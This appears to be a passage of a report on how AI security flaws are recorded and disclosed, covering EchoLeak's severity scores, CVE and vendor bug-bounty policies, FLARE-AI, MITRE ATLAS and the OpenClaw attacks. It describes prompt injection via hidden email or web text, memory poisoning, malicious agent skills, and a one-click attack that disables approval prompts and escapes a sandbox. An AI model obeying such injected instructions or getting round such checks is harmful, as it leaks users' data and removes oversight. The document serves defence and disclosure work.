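NIST rated the damage to confidentiality as high and found no other damage, so *S* is 0.56. It also judged that the harm stayed within the vulnerable system, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. Adding the 3.9 and rounding up gives 7.5.

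Microsoft also rated the damage to integrity as low, which means that an attacker could alter some data. This raises *S* to about 0.66. Microsoft also judged that the flaw in one component harmed something outside that component's control, which CVSS calls a change of scope. For such flaws, CVSS uses a different impact formula, which gives about 4.7 here, and multiplies the total by 1.08 to get a score of 9.3.

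Neither choice is clearly wrong. If Copilot and a user's mailbox are parts of one system, the harm stays inside it, but if they are separate systems, the flaw in Copilot exposed data in another system. Changing the scope alone would have raised NIST's score from 7.5 to 8.6. The record doesn't explain why the two organisations disagreed. In this case, the vendor rated the flaw in its own product as more severe than NIST did.

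CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate. Suppose a prompt injection works once in 50 tries. The scorer can rate the attack's complexity "low", which implies that an attacker can expect it to work repeatedly, or "high", which implies that success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. Choosing "high" can lower the score, even though an attacker who can send 100 emails may hardly care that most fail. For EchoLeak, it would have cut Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5 and NIST's from 7.5 to 5.9.

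The score is also a poor guide to the danger today. Microsoft recorded that nobody had shown working attack code and that an official fix existed. CVSS's optional adjustments for these facts would lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, but the headline figure leaves them out. GCVE also displays the Exploit Prediction Scoring System's estimate of the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 the estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of other vulnerabilities. Microsoft had fixed its servers 17 months earlier, so attackers would have had nothing to exploit unless the fix was incomplete.

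*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that four of the 264 AI vendors it studied had their own severity ratings for AI flaws. Microsoft publishes a table that rates common types of AI vulnerability. Google assesses impact and probability separately, while Meta lists reasons to reduce a payment, for instance if the exposed data was deliberately open to automated collection. A table organised by type is quick to apply and makes it easier to treat similar reports alike. Google's method allows for the likelihood of an attack, which matters more when a flaw works only some of the time. The only severity ratings in EchoLeak's CVE record are CVSS scores, so readers can't see how the flaw would rate in Microsoft's AI table.

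### Why AI flaws fit CVE badly

CVE works best when a flaw is in one product and its maker can fix it. Some AI flaws are like this. For example, certain file formats for storing models can contain hidden code that runs when a program loads the file. The maintainer of the loading software can block that code and announce which version is safe.

Prompt injection is harder to fit into a record. The same malicious email may work on an assistant one day and fail the next, so a security team that tries the attack twice, sees it fail and closes the report may have dismissed a real flaw. A fix may also leave the cause in place. A vendor can stop an assistant from loading an attacker's image, but the assistant may still follow instructions in the next malicious email. Gruss told Goldman that agents need either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data.

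Many products also share the same problem. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A system is at risk whenever it can access private data, reads text from attackers and can send data out. CVE can give each product its own number, but nothing in EchoLeak's record links it to this group. A shared label such as CWE-1427 would connect the records.

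The CVE Program has a working group on when an AI flaw should get a CVE number. *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from before the programme's 2025 conference show the group drafting a document to clarify the programme's position. Minutes from a later meeting describe a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, covering both model files and prompt injection. The group says most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar position.

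The argument for this position is that the application's maker decides what the model can do. The mailbox assistant's maker chose to let it read invoices and load images from unknown servers, and can change either choice without retraining the model. But if 50 applications use a model that is unusually easy to trick, this approach could produce 50 records that never mention the model, or none if each application's maker blames the model's supplier. NVIDIA releases models as well as software frameworks, so the rule would exempt some of its products from CVE records.

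It's also hard to count the AI flaws in CVE. The EchoLeak record has no field that marks a flaw as AI-related, so a search has to rely on words such as "Ai" and "Copilot". In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025. The agents check one another's work and classify each record as a flaw unrelated to AI, a flaw in the AI supply chain, or an attack on AI itself. Maugeri considers it an open question whether CVE can adequately capture AI flaws.

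The people who would have to decide these difficult cases are already busy. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 18,247 new CVE records in roughly the first 15 weeks of 2026, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers receive more reports than they can keep up with, some of them completely wrong. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) records that almost half of poll respondents at its July 2026 conference worked on receiving and validating reports, and that participants described sharply rising workloads. Most of these reports presumably concern ordinary software, but they take up the same reviewers' time. Reviewers with a long queue are likely to neglect a prompt injection that needs 50 tries to reproduce.

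### What vendors will and won't accept

In a disclosure policy, a vendor states which reports it wants from outsiders. Some vendors also pay for valid reports through a bug bounty. These policies and bounties affect which flaws people look for and report, but they don't determine which flaws get a CVE number.

Piao and colleagues took their 264 vendors from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on the main bug-bounty platforms and through search engines, and found a policy or security contact for 168 vendors. The other 96, or 36%, had no channel for reporting a flaw. About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty.

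Only 48 of the vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text from these vendors' policies into 422 passages and labelled each by subject. Two of them independently labelled a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed. The team then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
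| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model, for example by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (inventing false information) | 1 | 6 |

At most 8 of the 264 AI vendors exclude jailbreaks by name, and the great majority don't mention them, so these numbers don't show that most vendors reject jailbreaks. There is a fairly clear pattern among the vendors that do mention them. They readily accept a report that describes what an attacker gained, such as another customer's data, but are more likely to reject one that describes what the model said. A researcher reporting a prompt injection would therefore do well to show stolen data, because a report that only shows the model following an attacker's instructions could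 easily be rejected.

A vendor may still accept reports of AI vulnerabilities if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has such a policy, but it has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. The platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added OWASP's list of language-model risks to the categories that researchers can choose when they submit a report. Researchers can therefore report such a flaw to a vendor with an old policy, but they can't tell from the categories whether the vendor will accept it.

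Rewards might also influence what researchers look for. Piao and colleagues found 33 bug bounties that published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for ordinary flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious ordinary one. The pay is fairly good for flaws within a policy's scope, but a researcher who reports an excluded jailbreak may get nothing.

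Vendor policies have lagged behind some research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and in 2023 Google and Microsoft became the first of the 264 vendors to say they accepted reports of such attacks. The earliest mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found was in Tripadvisor's 2018 policy, which excluded the travel site's AI product from its bounty. Vendors may have accepted some AI reports under general rules before their policies mentioned AI, so the dates show when they made their position public.

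### The vendors' reasons

The most common reason for excluding AI flaws, given by eight vendors, was that a report showed too little impact on security. Seven said the supposed attack was just the model behaving as expected. Five objected that a result couldn't be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing at them, because no other customer is harmed. But it doesn't apply when someone uses a jailbroken model to attack another person, or to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's text harms another user.

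Google also argues that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" and sends reports about them to a separate programme. An email assistant that can write a polite reminder can also write a convincing fraudulent invoice, and no small code change would remove only the second ability. OpenAI similarly says that problems in a model are not standalone bugs that its engineers can fix directly. Piao and colleagues compare this with spell checkers, because nobody expects their makers to stop them from correcting the spelling in abusive text.

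These are good reasons not to offer a bounty for every harmful reply, but weaker reasons not to keep a public record. Customers need to know about a risk the vendor can't remove more than about one it has already fixed. Poor reproducibility is also a weak objection, since a vendor could ask the researcher to run the attack 100 times and report how often it worked. The CVE Program's guidance for researchers who assign CVE numbers also says that a publicly disclosed flaw meeting its criteria should get one, whatever its severity.

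Some vendors accept reports of AI problems that their main programme excludes. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, that take these reports by email or through a form but offer no reward. The researchers could not tell which department reads the reports. A safety team may study them carefully, but it has no obvious reason to request a CVE number for a problem that the company has already said is not a vulnerability.

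Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to find gaps in what the policies cover. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up about 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, which may favour visible failures, such as offensive replies, over hidden ones, such as an attack that secretly copies files. Even so, vendors don't treat many publicly reported failures as vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues want vendors to track these failures and share the data with outside researchers, but don't insist that bug bounties cover them.

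### What stays inside the company

Bug-bounty policies show only how companies handle reports from outsiders. Piao and colleagues did not examine red teaming, and they could not see the scope of ten private bounty programmes, which are open only to invited researchers. A company's own red team works under even less public scrutiny. Its members sign confidentiality terms as part of the job, and the company decides whether to publish their findings.

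Secrecy protects users while the vendor prepares a fix. If Microsoft had described EchoLeak in February 2025, criminals could have used the attack before the fix was ready. Once the product is fixed, this reason for secrecy weakens, and the remaining reasons are mostly commercial: a published flaw may embarrass the company, help a competitor or reveal how its defences work. Microsoft's FFmpeg case study is a compromise, since other engineers can learn from it even though it doesn't identify the product.

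An outside company, Aim, helped set the timetable for making EchoLeak public. Aim intended to publish its research, so Microsoft had a reason to finish the fix and prepare a record by the publication date. When an internal red team finds a flaw, no outside party is waiting to publish it.

Competition makes companies less likely to warn one another about flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. If a red team at one laboratory finds an attack that works on several companies' models, its employer may therefore be the only company that benefits.

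### Sending one report to everyone affected

An outsider who wants to warn several companies about a flaw has to fill in a separate form for each. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many AI researchers in these discussions didn't know the reporting channels existed, even those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

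The 12 systems collect very different information. OpenAI's form for vulnerabilities has 7 fields and MITRE ATLAS's has 53. Most systems record which model is affected but not how the reporter accessed it, although Claude, for instance, might behave differently on Anthropic's website than inside another company's coding tool. Only two record whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, which a security team needs to know to decide how urgent it is. Three allow anonymous reports.

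Suppose a researcher finds that one hidden instruction works against assistants from three companies. To warn them, the researcher has to find each company's reporting form, check whether its policy covers prompt injection, and describe the same attack three times. A security agency and a public database would each require another form. Many people would probably stop after the first form, and some post the attack on social media instead.

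FLARE-AI is an open-source form intended to replace this repeated work. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing such evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, though a detailed report can have up to 30.

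The finished report is a file that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can choose developers, security agencies and databases to receive it, or just download it, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy. If the report names a model, the system suggests relevant recipients. FLARE-AI's list of flaw types draws on OWASP's Top 10 lists, and its format is compatible with CVE, CWE and AVID. Unlike most bug bounties, FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw, an approach Longpre and others had already supported in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

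Longpre and colleagues don't yet know whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tested early versions by submitting real flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing questions, but no one has compared the form's results with those of existing systems. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that a service handling many unpatched flaws could attract attackers, and that connecting to it will be easier for large companies than for small ones.

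OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop FLARE-AI, so reports sent through it are more likely to reach someone who can act on them. But FLARE-AI mainly helps with delivering reports, and a company that receives one can still decide that a jailbreak is outside its policy, fix a flaw without publishing a record, or do nothing. The form also can't help much with internal findings, because an employee would need the company's permission to submit them.

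### The volunteer alternative

AVID can record a flaw as a vulnerability without the vendor's agreement, and several reports can support one entry. However, none of the 40 vulnerabilities that Krawczyk and colleagues counted in AVID dates from after 2023. Two of the ten reports are from 2025, so the project was still active, but two reports in a year can't cover an industry in which a single competition produced more than 62,000 successful attacks.

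AVID's form has only six compulsory fields, fewer than MITRE ATLAS's or CISA's, so its length can't explain the lack of entries. Volunteers can also run a large catalogue. The AI Incident Database, which depends on public submissions too, had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. Its contributors can often start from a publicly available news story, whereas someone who wants to add a technical flaw to AVID has to find it or persuade the finder to share it. A company's red team has little reason to send its findings to a volunteer database.

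## MITRE ATLAS: recording attack techniques and case studies

Microsoft has published some of its red teams' findings in ATLAS, a catalogue it helped create. In October 2020, Microsoft released the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix with MITRE and eleven other organisations, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021. Unlike a CVE record, an ATLAS entry describes an attack in general enough terms that owners of other systems can look for the same attack.

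### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

MITRE lists the eleven others as Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Microsoft contributed lessons from its own experience, including that attackers usually steal a model because the copy helps them fool the original, and that they combine attacks on machine learning with ordinary methods such as phishing. Researchers at Toronto, Cardiff and Carnegie Mellon gave advice because most of the work on attacks on machine learning was academic.

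MITRE brought the format of ATT&CK, its older catalogue, and a reputation for neutrality. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief futurist, argued that companies would share data on real attacks only with a trustworthy party that kept some of it private. But Microsoft supplied the most contributors on an early MITRE list, 14 of 36, while MITRE, NVIDIA and the Berryville Institute supplied four each.

Microsoft justified the project with a survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. Many security analysts saw attacks on machine learning as a future problem. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* later reported that almost 90% of organisations did not know how to secure these systems. That figure is presumably the same 25 out of 28, but the percentage makes it sound like a measurement of the whole industry.

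Clancy was less worried than his partners. He thought people often overstated the risks of AI, and said that attackers targeting infrastructure don't usually go for the AI first. He added that the electricity industry considers squirrels the power grid's most dangerous adversary.

### The first case studies

The matrix came with case studies, short accounts of single attacks. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* contains eleven early ones, and in three of them the attackers were not researchers or testers. Twitter users coordinated to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay offensive language, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. Someone uploaded altered copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a site for sharing suspicious files, and several security products began to classify them as ransomware, although most of the copies wouldn't run. In the third, criminals turned photographs into videos of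 blinking faces and used a fake camera app to pass a face recognition check in their victims' names.

Researchers and red teams carried out the other eight. Microsoft's teams attacked two of the company's own products, and MITRE's red team fooled a commercial face identification service. Outside researchers got past the email filter Proofpoint and the malware detector Cylance, copied the behaviour of online translation services, and trained their own version of OpenAI's GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. Another researcher found that anyone could register an account on the code repository of Clearview AI, a face recognition company. That case involved no attack on machine learning, but MITRE included it to show that AI systems need ordinary security too.

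Microsoft described the matrix as "grounded in real attacks on ML systems". This is fair if "real" describes the targets, since MITRE asked for attacks on production, commercial systems, but readers could easily think it describes the attackers. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) said that production systems "can and have been compromised", and gave as its example Microsoft's test of its own cloud service.

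### Tactics, techniques and procedures

Each column of the ATT&CK matrix is a *tactic*, the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The entries in a column are *techniques*, the methods that can achieve that goal. A *procedure* is what one attacker did in one case, and a *mitigation* is a defence against a technique. Microsoft wanted this format because security analysts already used ATT&CK and wouldn't have to learn a new scheme.

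For the mailbox assistant, the procedure is to send an email with instructions in white text. The technique is indirect prompt injection, which MITRE (2026) lists under the tactic "Execution". MITRE's suggested mitigations include restricting the tools that an agent can use on untrusted data.

The early case studies show why it is useful to record a technique separately from the product attacked, since attackers used substitute models against several different products. Researchers testing Proofpoint's email filter noticed that it put its scores in email headers. They used the scores to train a copy of the filter, searched the copy for ways to get a better score, and then wrote malicious emails that the real filter let through. Researchers at Berkeley trained a copy of the translation services and found inputs that made the real ones drop sentences or produce vulgar text. MITRE's team also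 practised on a substitute model before it attacked the face identification service.

The products have almost nothing in common, but in each case the attackers built a stand-in for a model they couldn't inspect. ATLAS lists this technique as "Create Proxy AI Model", according to the copy of the catalogue in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). Proofpoint's customers could look up the flaw in that product under CVE-2019-20634. A company that sells a different filter would learn more from the technique, for instance that it should be careful about showing its filter's scores to outsiders.

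ATLAS reuses 14 tactics from ATT&CK and adds two of its own, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. "AI Model Access" covers how an attacker reaches a model, and "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations such as training a proxy model. Some of the borrowed tactics have a wider meaning in ATLAS. For example, in MITRE's July 2026 data file, "Defense Evasion" includes fooling malware detectors that use AI.

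MITRE warned readers that the 2020 matrix listed only known attacks, didn't rank them by risk, and offered no definitive defences. MITRE has since added mitigations, but ATLAS still doesn't rank attacks by risk.

### Microsoft's attack on its own Azure service

One of the two Microsoft exercises is now case study AML.CS0010. Microsoft's Azure Red Team and Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team attacked an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform, to disrupt it. PromptRiskDB, which copies ATLAS records, divides the exercise into eight steps. The last column of the table shows whether each step required any knowledge of machine learning.

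| Step | What the team did | ATLAS tactic | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance | Ordinary method, aimed at a model |
| 2 | Entered the network with a valid account | Initial Access | Ordinary intrusion |
| 3 | Found the model file and its training data | Collection | Ordinary method, aimed at a model |
| 4 | Copied both out of the network | Exfiltration | Ordinary intrusion |
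| 5 | Used the copy to create inputs that would fool the model | AI Attack Staging | Specific to machine learning |
| 6 | Reached the live model through an exposed programming interface | AI Model Access | Ordinary method, aimed at a model |
| 7 | Sent the inputs to check that they worked | AI Attack Staging | Specific to machine learning |
| 8 | Sent them again to evade the model | Impact | Specific to machine learning |

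The intrusion made the rest of the attack much easier because it gave the team full access to the model. At step 5 they used that access to search for adversarial examples, a method called white-box optimisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that real attackers rarely have such access, but this exercise shows one way they might get it. Because the attack relied on this access, Microsoft could have stopped it without making the model more robust, for example by keeping the model file where an ordinary account couldn't read it.

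The line between the two kinds of step is partly subjective. In 2020, MITRE's examples of traditional techniques were using the valid account and using the programming interface. A later summary, which AVID (2023) reproduces, lists data theft instead of the interface. The 2020 description also had no separate step for taking the files out of the network.

The steps omit much of what an engineer would want to know, including what the service did, what the adversarial inputs looked like, how many the team tried and how Microsoft fixed the problem. Dark Reading describes what may be the same exercise, in which Microsoft's red team attacked a portal where employees request computing resources. The target was a model that decides which physical machine will run each request. An attacker who could fool such a model might overload one machine, which would explain how misclassification could disrupt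 a service.

The red team in Dark Reading's account started with working credentials, assuming that a real attacker could get them by phishing or from a reused password. Testers often do this to save time. If this was the same exercise as the one in AML.CS0010, the team assumed step 2 and never had to show that it could steal an account, though a reader couldn't tell this from the case study's eight steps.

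AVID added the case study as a separate entry in March 2023. The entry credits the "Microsoft AI Red Team" and files the exercise under software vulnerability, information leak and adversarial example. A combined count of ATLAS and AVID entries therefore includes this test twice. The entries don't help customers, because the service was internal and AVID names it only as "Internal Microsoft Azure Service".

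Microsoft's other exercise targeted a new product that runs AI on devices outside the data centre. The team did not need to steal anything because a version of the model was publicly available. It built an automated system that kept making changes to an image, each too small for a person to notice, until the model misclassified it. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion* labels this case an "exercise". Since October 2021, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), the page for each technique has shown examples of its use from the case studies.

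### How a case study gets in

In 2020, contributors emailed the project a summary of each attack. The attack had to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system in commercial production, and the contributor needed permission to share the details. Contributors can now upload a file on the ATLAS website. According to the project's description of its data, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the website checks each file against a schema, a template of the fields it should contain.

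A schema can catch a missing field, but reviewers need evidence to establish whether the attack happened as described. The public often has no such evidence. MITRE's early page cites news articles, slides or a CVE record for many of the outside researchers' attacks, but it cites no source for the two Microsoft exercises or for MITRE's own.

Microsoft and MITRE chose the first entries together, and both said they had vetted the attacks as effective against production systems. Microsoft was therefore reviewing some of its own tests. There is no sign that it exaggerated, and a company has little to gain by inventing a successful attack on itself. The greater risk is that a company will submit only findings it has already fixed or doesn't mind publishing.

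Security firms also contribute techniques. In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique) that MITRE had developed with Zenity. All but one concern agents or the documents and services that AI systems draw on.

One new technique is "AI Agent Context Poisoning", planting false information or instructions in what an agent remembers. It has separate sub-techniques for an agent's long-term memory and for a single conversation. If the email to the mailbox assistant plants an instruction in its memory, the assistant might keep leaking invoices after the user deletes the email. Other techniques cover stealing passwords from an agent's settings, changing those settings, and sending data out through the agent's tools.

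The same release renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The old name suggests that an attacker has broken a plugin. The new one also covers an attacker who gets an agent to misuse a working tool, so it better describes many attacks on agents. Anyone comparing old and new findings has to know that both labels refer to the same technique.

### From 30 techniques to 101

ATLAS grew slowly at first. MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) gives the size of the first release, and later figures come from MITRE's update notes and from copies of its data.

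| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

MITRE added 36 techniques in the four years to September 2025 and another 35 in the next eight months. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* puts the total at 84 by November 2025, so about half of those 35 came in the first two months. EC-Council, a training company, currently counts 170 techniques, which probably includes sub-techniques. The table's May 2026 figure for sub-techniques is 170 minus 101.

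This growth may not match the increase in attacks on AI, because MITRE can raise the count by dividing one technique into several, and more contributors will produce more case studies even if attackers do nothing new. But agents did give attackers more to exploit, because an agent has tools, stored passwords and a memory that an image classifier lacks.

Some of the growth came from the Secure AI project, whose participants included Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. In May 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense credited the project with helping to produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The center thanked 16 companies by name but didn't say what each contributed, so readers can't tell which entries began as a member's red-team finding.

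Secure AI also introduced monthly ATLAS releases and an easier way to submit entries. Members and MITRE staff have begun to turn techniques into scripts that let a company imitate an attack on its own systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The user can choose which model to attack. The center plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automated attack exercises. Many other companies could then test their own systems against a technique that one red team found.

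### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

Since September 2025, the ATLAS data has included a maturity rating for each technique, which describes the strength of the evidence for it. A technique is *feasible* if someone has shown that it works in a research or academic setting. It is *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system. It is *realized* if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Secure AI later added a filter, so a defender with little time can hide techniques that attackers haven't yet used.

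Red-team tests can raise a technique's rating from "feasible" to "demonstrated", but not to "realized", however many succeed. All the successful attacks in Gray Swan's competitions together would support no more than "demonstrated", the rating MITRE gave to prompt injection against agents in February 2026.

The scale measures evidence, not frequency. One confirmed attack is enough for "realized", and further attacks don't change the rating. A technique may stay at "demonstrated" while criminals use it every day, if the victims don't notice or don't tell anyone. Each rating covers a whole technique, so an attack on one kind of product can change the rating for products that nobody has attacked.

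ATLAS labels its case studies as exercises or incidents, but people who describe ATLAS often leave the label out. CyberDefenders refers to "57 real case studies" and EC-Council to 57 "real-world" ones, while Vectra AI says the case studies document real-world attacks. MITRE's *ATLAS*, however, lists three sources for the catalogue: real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and academic research into what is possible.

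### The OpenClaw investigation

On 9 February 2026, MITRE published a report on four attacks on OpenClaw, a new open-source agent that had become popular in late January. OpenClaw, previously called ClawdBot and then MoltBot, can run commands and use a person's accounts without asking at every step. The report was the first of a planned series of rapid responses to events in AI security.

| Date | Attack | Who showed it |
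|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Take over agents whose control pages are open to the internet | A security researcher |
| 26 January | Publish an add-on with a hidden malicious prompt | Security researchers |
| 1 February | Get a user to click a link that gives the attacker control of the computer | A security researcher |
| 3 February | Hide instructions in a web page that turn the agent into a remote-controlled tool | HiddenLayer |

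In the first case, the researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages that anyone could open. The configuration file contained passwords for connected services, and the researcher gained full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran, by typing requests into the chat window. An attacker would hardly have needed an AI-specific technique, because the agent was built to carry out requests and did so for anyone who opened the page.

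The add-on attack took place on ClawdHub, a site where people share "skills" for the agent. The researchers put in a skill a malicious prompt that could make the agent run any code on the user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the site to make the skill look trustworthy, and MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

The attack of 1 February combined several weaknesses. A web page sent a forged request to the OpenClaw software on the user's machine, which changed the agent's settings. The attacker could then turn off the user-approval prompts, escape the sandbox meant to contain the agent, and run commands on the computer. The attack took milliseconds after the user clicked.

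HiddenLayer hid text in a web page. The text imitated the special markers OpenClaw uses to control its model, so the model treated it as a genuine instruction and called a tool that could run commands without restriction. The resulting script added the attacker's instructions to the agent's future system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. From then on, the attacker could send new commands from a remote server.

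MITRE gives a CVE number only for the one-click attack, CVE-2026-25253. The report argues that the most dangerous attacks on such agents may exploit trust, settings and autonomy instead of low-level bugs. ATLAS can describe these attacks, which don't fit well into CVE.

The report is less careful about what its evidence shows. It calls the four cases "critical incidents", but all four were discoveries or demonstrations by researchers. The first comes closest to an incident, because the exposed control pages belonged to real users. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes that MITRE had worked out which techniques "adversaries rely on". The report also treats maturity as a stand-in for how likely an attack is. Four cases in ten days can show which attacks researchers found first, but not which ones criminals prefer.

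MITRE also says it discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". This is an odd description, since techniques are useful because they apply to more than one product. MITRE had already developed at least five of the techniques in the report's table with Zenity, including context poisoning and stealing passwords from an agent's settings. MITRE rates most techniques in the table as "demonstrated", but rates supply-chain compromise and sending data out through an agent's tools as "realized". None of the four cases involves a criminal, so the evidence for "realized" must come from attacks on other systems.

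MITRE listed the mitigations for three techniques as "still under investigation": malicious links, escape from the sandbox and changes to the agent's configuration. These techniques are the main parts of the one-click attack. Defenders learned about the attack quickly but got little help from the table in stopping it.

### What testers try and what attackers do

Eight of the first eleven case studies and all four OpenClaw cases came from researchers or red teams. ATLAS may therefore document testers' techniques better than attackers'. That would be a concern, because red teams need to work with real threats. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's machine-learning research in 2020, made this point when the matrix came out, saying that people who try to imagine every possible problem "never get anywhere".

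But those proportions don't show how common real attacks are, because victims often don't report them. A catalogue that accepted only confirmed attacks would be short, and it would leave out dangerous techniques until a victim reported an attack that used them.

The OpenClaw case partly supports the argument for early warning. Cheek (2026), in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, reports that criminals began attacking OpenClaw within 72 hours of its wide adoption in late January. If so, the attacks began before MITRE published its report on 9 February. Cheek works for Flare, which sells information about such threats, so the claim needs independent confirmation. The relevant ATLAS entries, however, were four months old by then. A company that had read the entry on passwords in agent settings could have stored its passwords elsewhere before installing OpenClaw.

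It's less clear that the attackers used those techniques. Cheek's list of their methods begins with remote code execution, a kind of flaw security teams knew about long before ATLAS. Memory poisoning would be a better example. AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS* reports that in February 2026, five months after the technique entered the catalogue, Microsoft confirmed that real attackers had used it. AI Era is an unsigned website, though, so this is weak evidence until someone checks it against Microsoft's own account.

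A few correct predictions wouldn't show that ATLAS predicts attacks well, because a long enough list of techniques will include some that attackers later use. A fairer test would be to count how many of the techniques rated feasible or demonstrated in September 2025 were rated realized two years later, and how many real attacks used techniques missing from the catalogue. MITRE's monthly data files should make the first count possible by late 2027. The second depends on victims and vendors reporting attacks, for instance to the incident-sharing database that MITRE runs alongside ATLAS.

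Until then, how a defender should use the ratings depends on the consequences of a mistake. Keeping passwords out of an agent's settings is easy, so a demonstration is enough reason to do it. Rebuilding a product so that its agent never reads untrusted text is expensive and may remove the feature customers paid for. A company could reasonably want evidence of real attacks first, unless the agent has access to something the company can't risk losing.

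## Taxonomies of how AI systems fail

ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, so it has no entry for an accident such as sending an invoice to the wrong Anna. A taxonomy of failure modes can include such accidents because it sorts many findings, usually from many products, by what went wrong.

Suppose a red team tricks the mailbox assistant with an email, a calendar invitation, a shared document, and a second email that plants a lasting instruction in the assistant's memory. The first three attacks differ only in how the text reaches the model, and a defence against one would probably help against the others. The fourth is different because the instruction outlasts the email, so someone has to find and remove the stored copy, and the developer has to restrict what the assistant may store. The team therefore has good reason to report two failure modes rather than four.

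A category is worth having if two people would sort the same findings into it, a tester can check a product for it, and it leads engineers to a defence they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. Many categories that companies have published meet only some of these conditions.

### Microsoft's first taxonomy for agents

Microsoft published a list of failure modes for older kinds of AI in 2019, a year before the threat matrix that became ATLAS. In April 2025 its AI Red Team published another list for agents, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. They looked for failures in five abilities that most agents have at least some of: making decisions, observing their surroundings, acting on them, remembering, and working with other agents.

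Bryan and colleagues used failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a design could fail and what would happen if it did. Engineers often also score each failure for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect. Bryan and colleagues give no scores, so a reader can't tell which failures to deal with first. They do call indirect prompt injection "potentially the most significant failure mode".

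The team interviewed outside agent developers and worked with groups across Microsoft, including the Security Response Center. It also tested existing agents and reviewed their code and threat models. In its announcement, Microsoft says the red team first catalogued failures in the company's own agents, then colleagues checked the list and the interviews helped refine it. A year later, Microsoft described the same taxonomy as "largely forward-looking". These accounts don't quite contradict each other, but they suggest different amounts of initial evidence for the taxonomy. Bryan and colleagues don't mark which failures testers had produced and which the team had only imagined, a distinction that ATLAS now makes with its maturity ratings.

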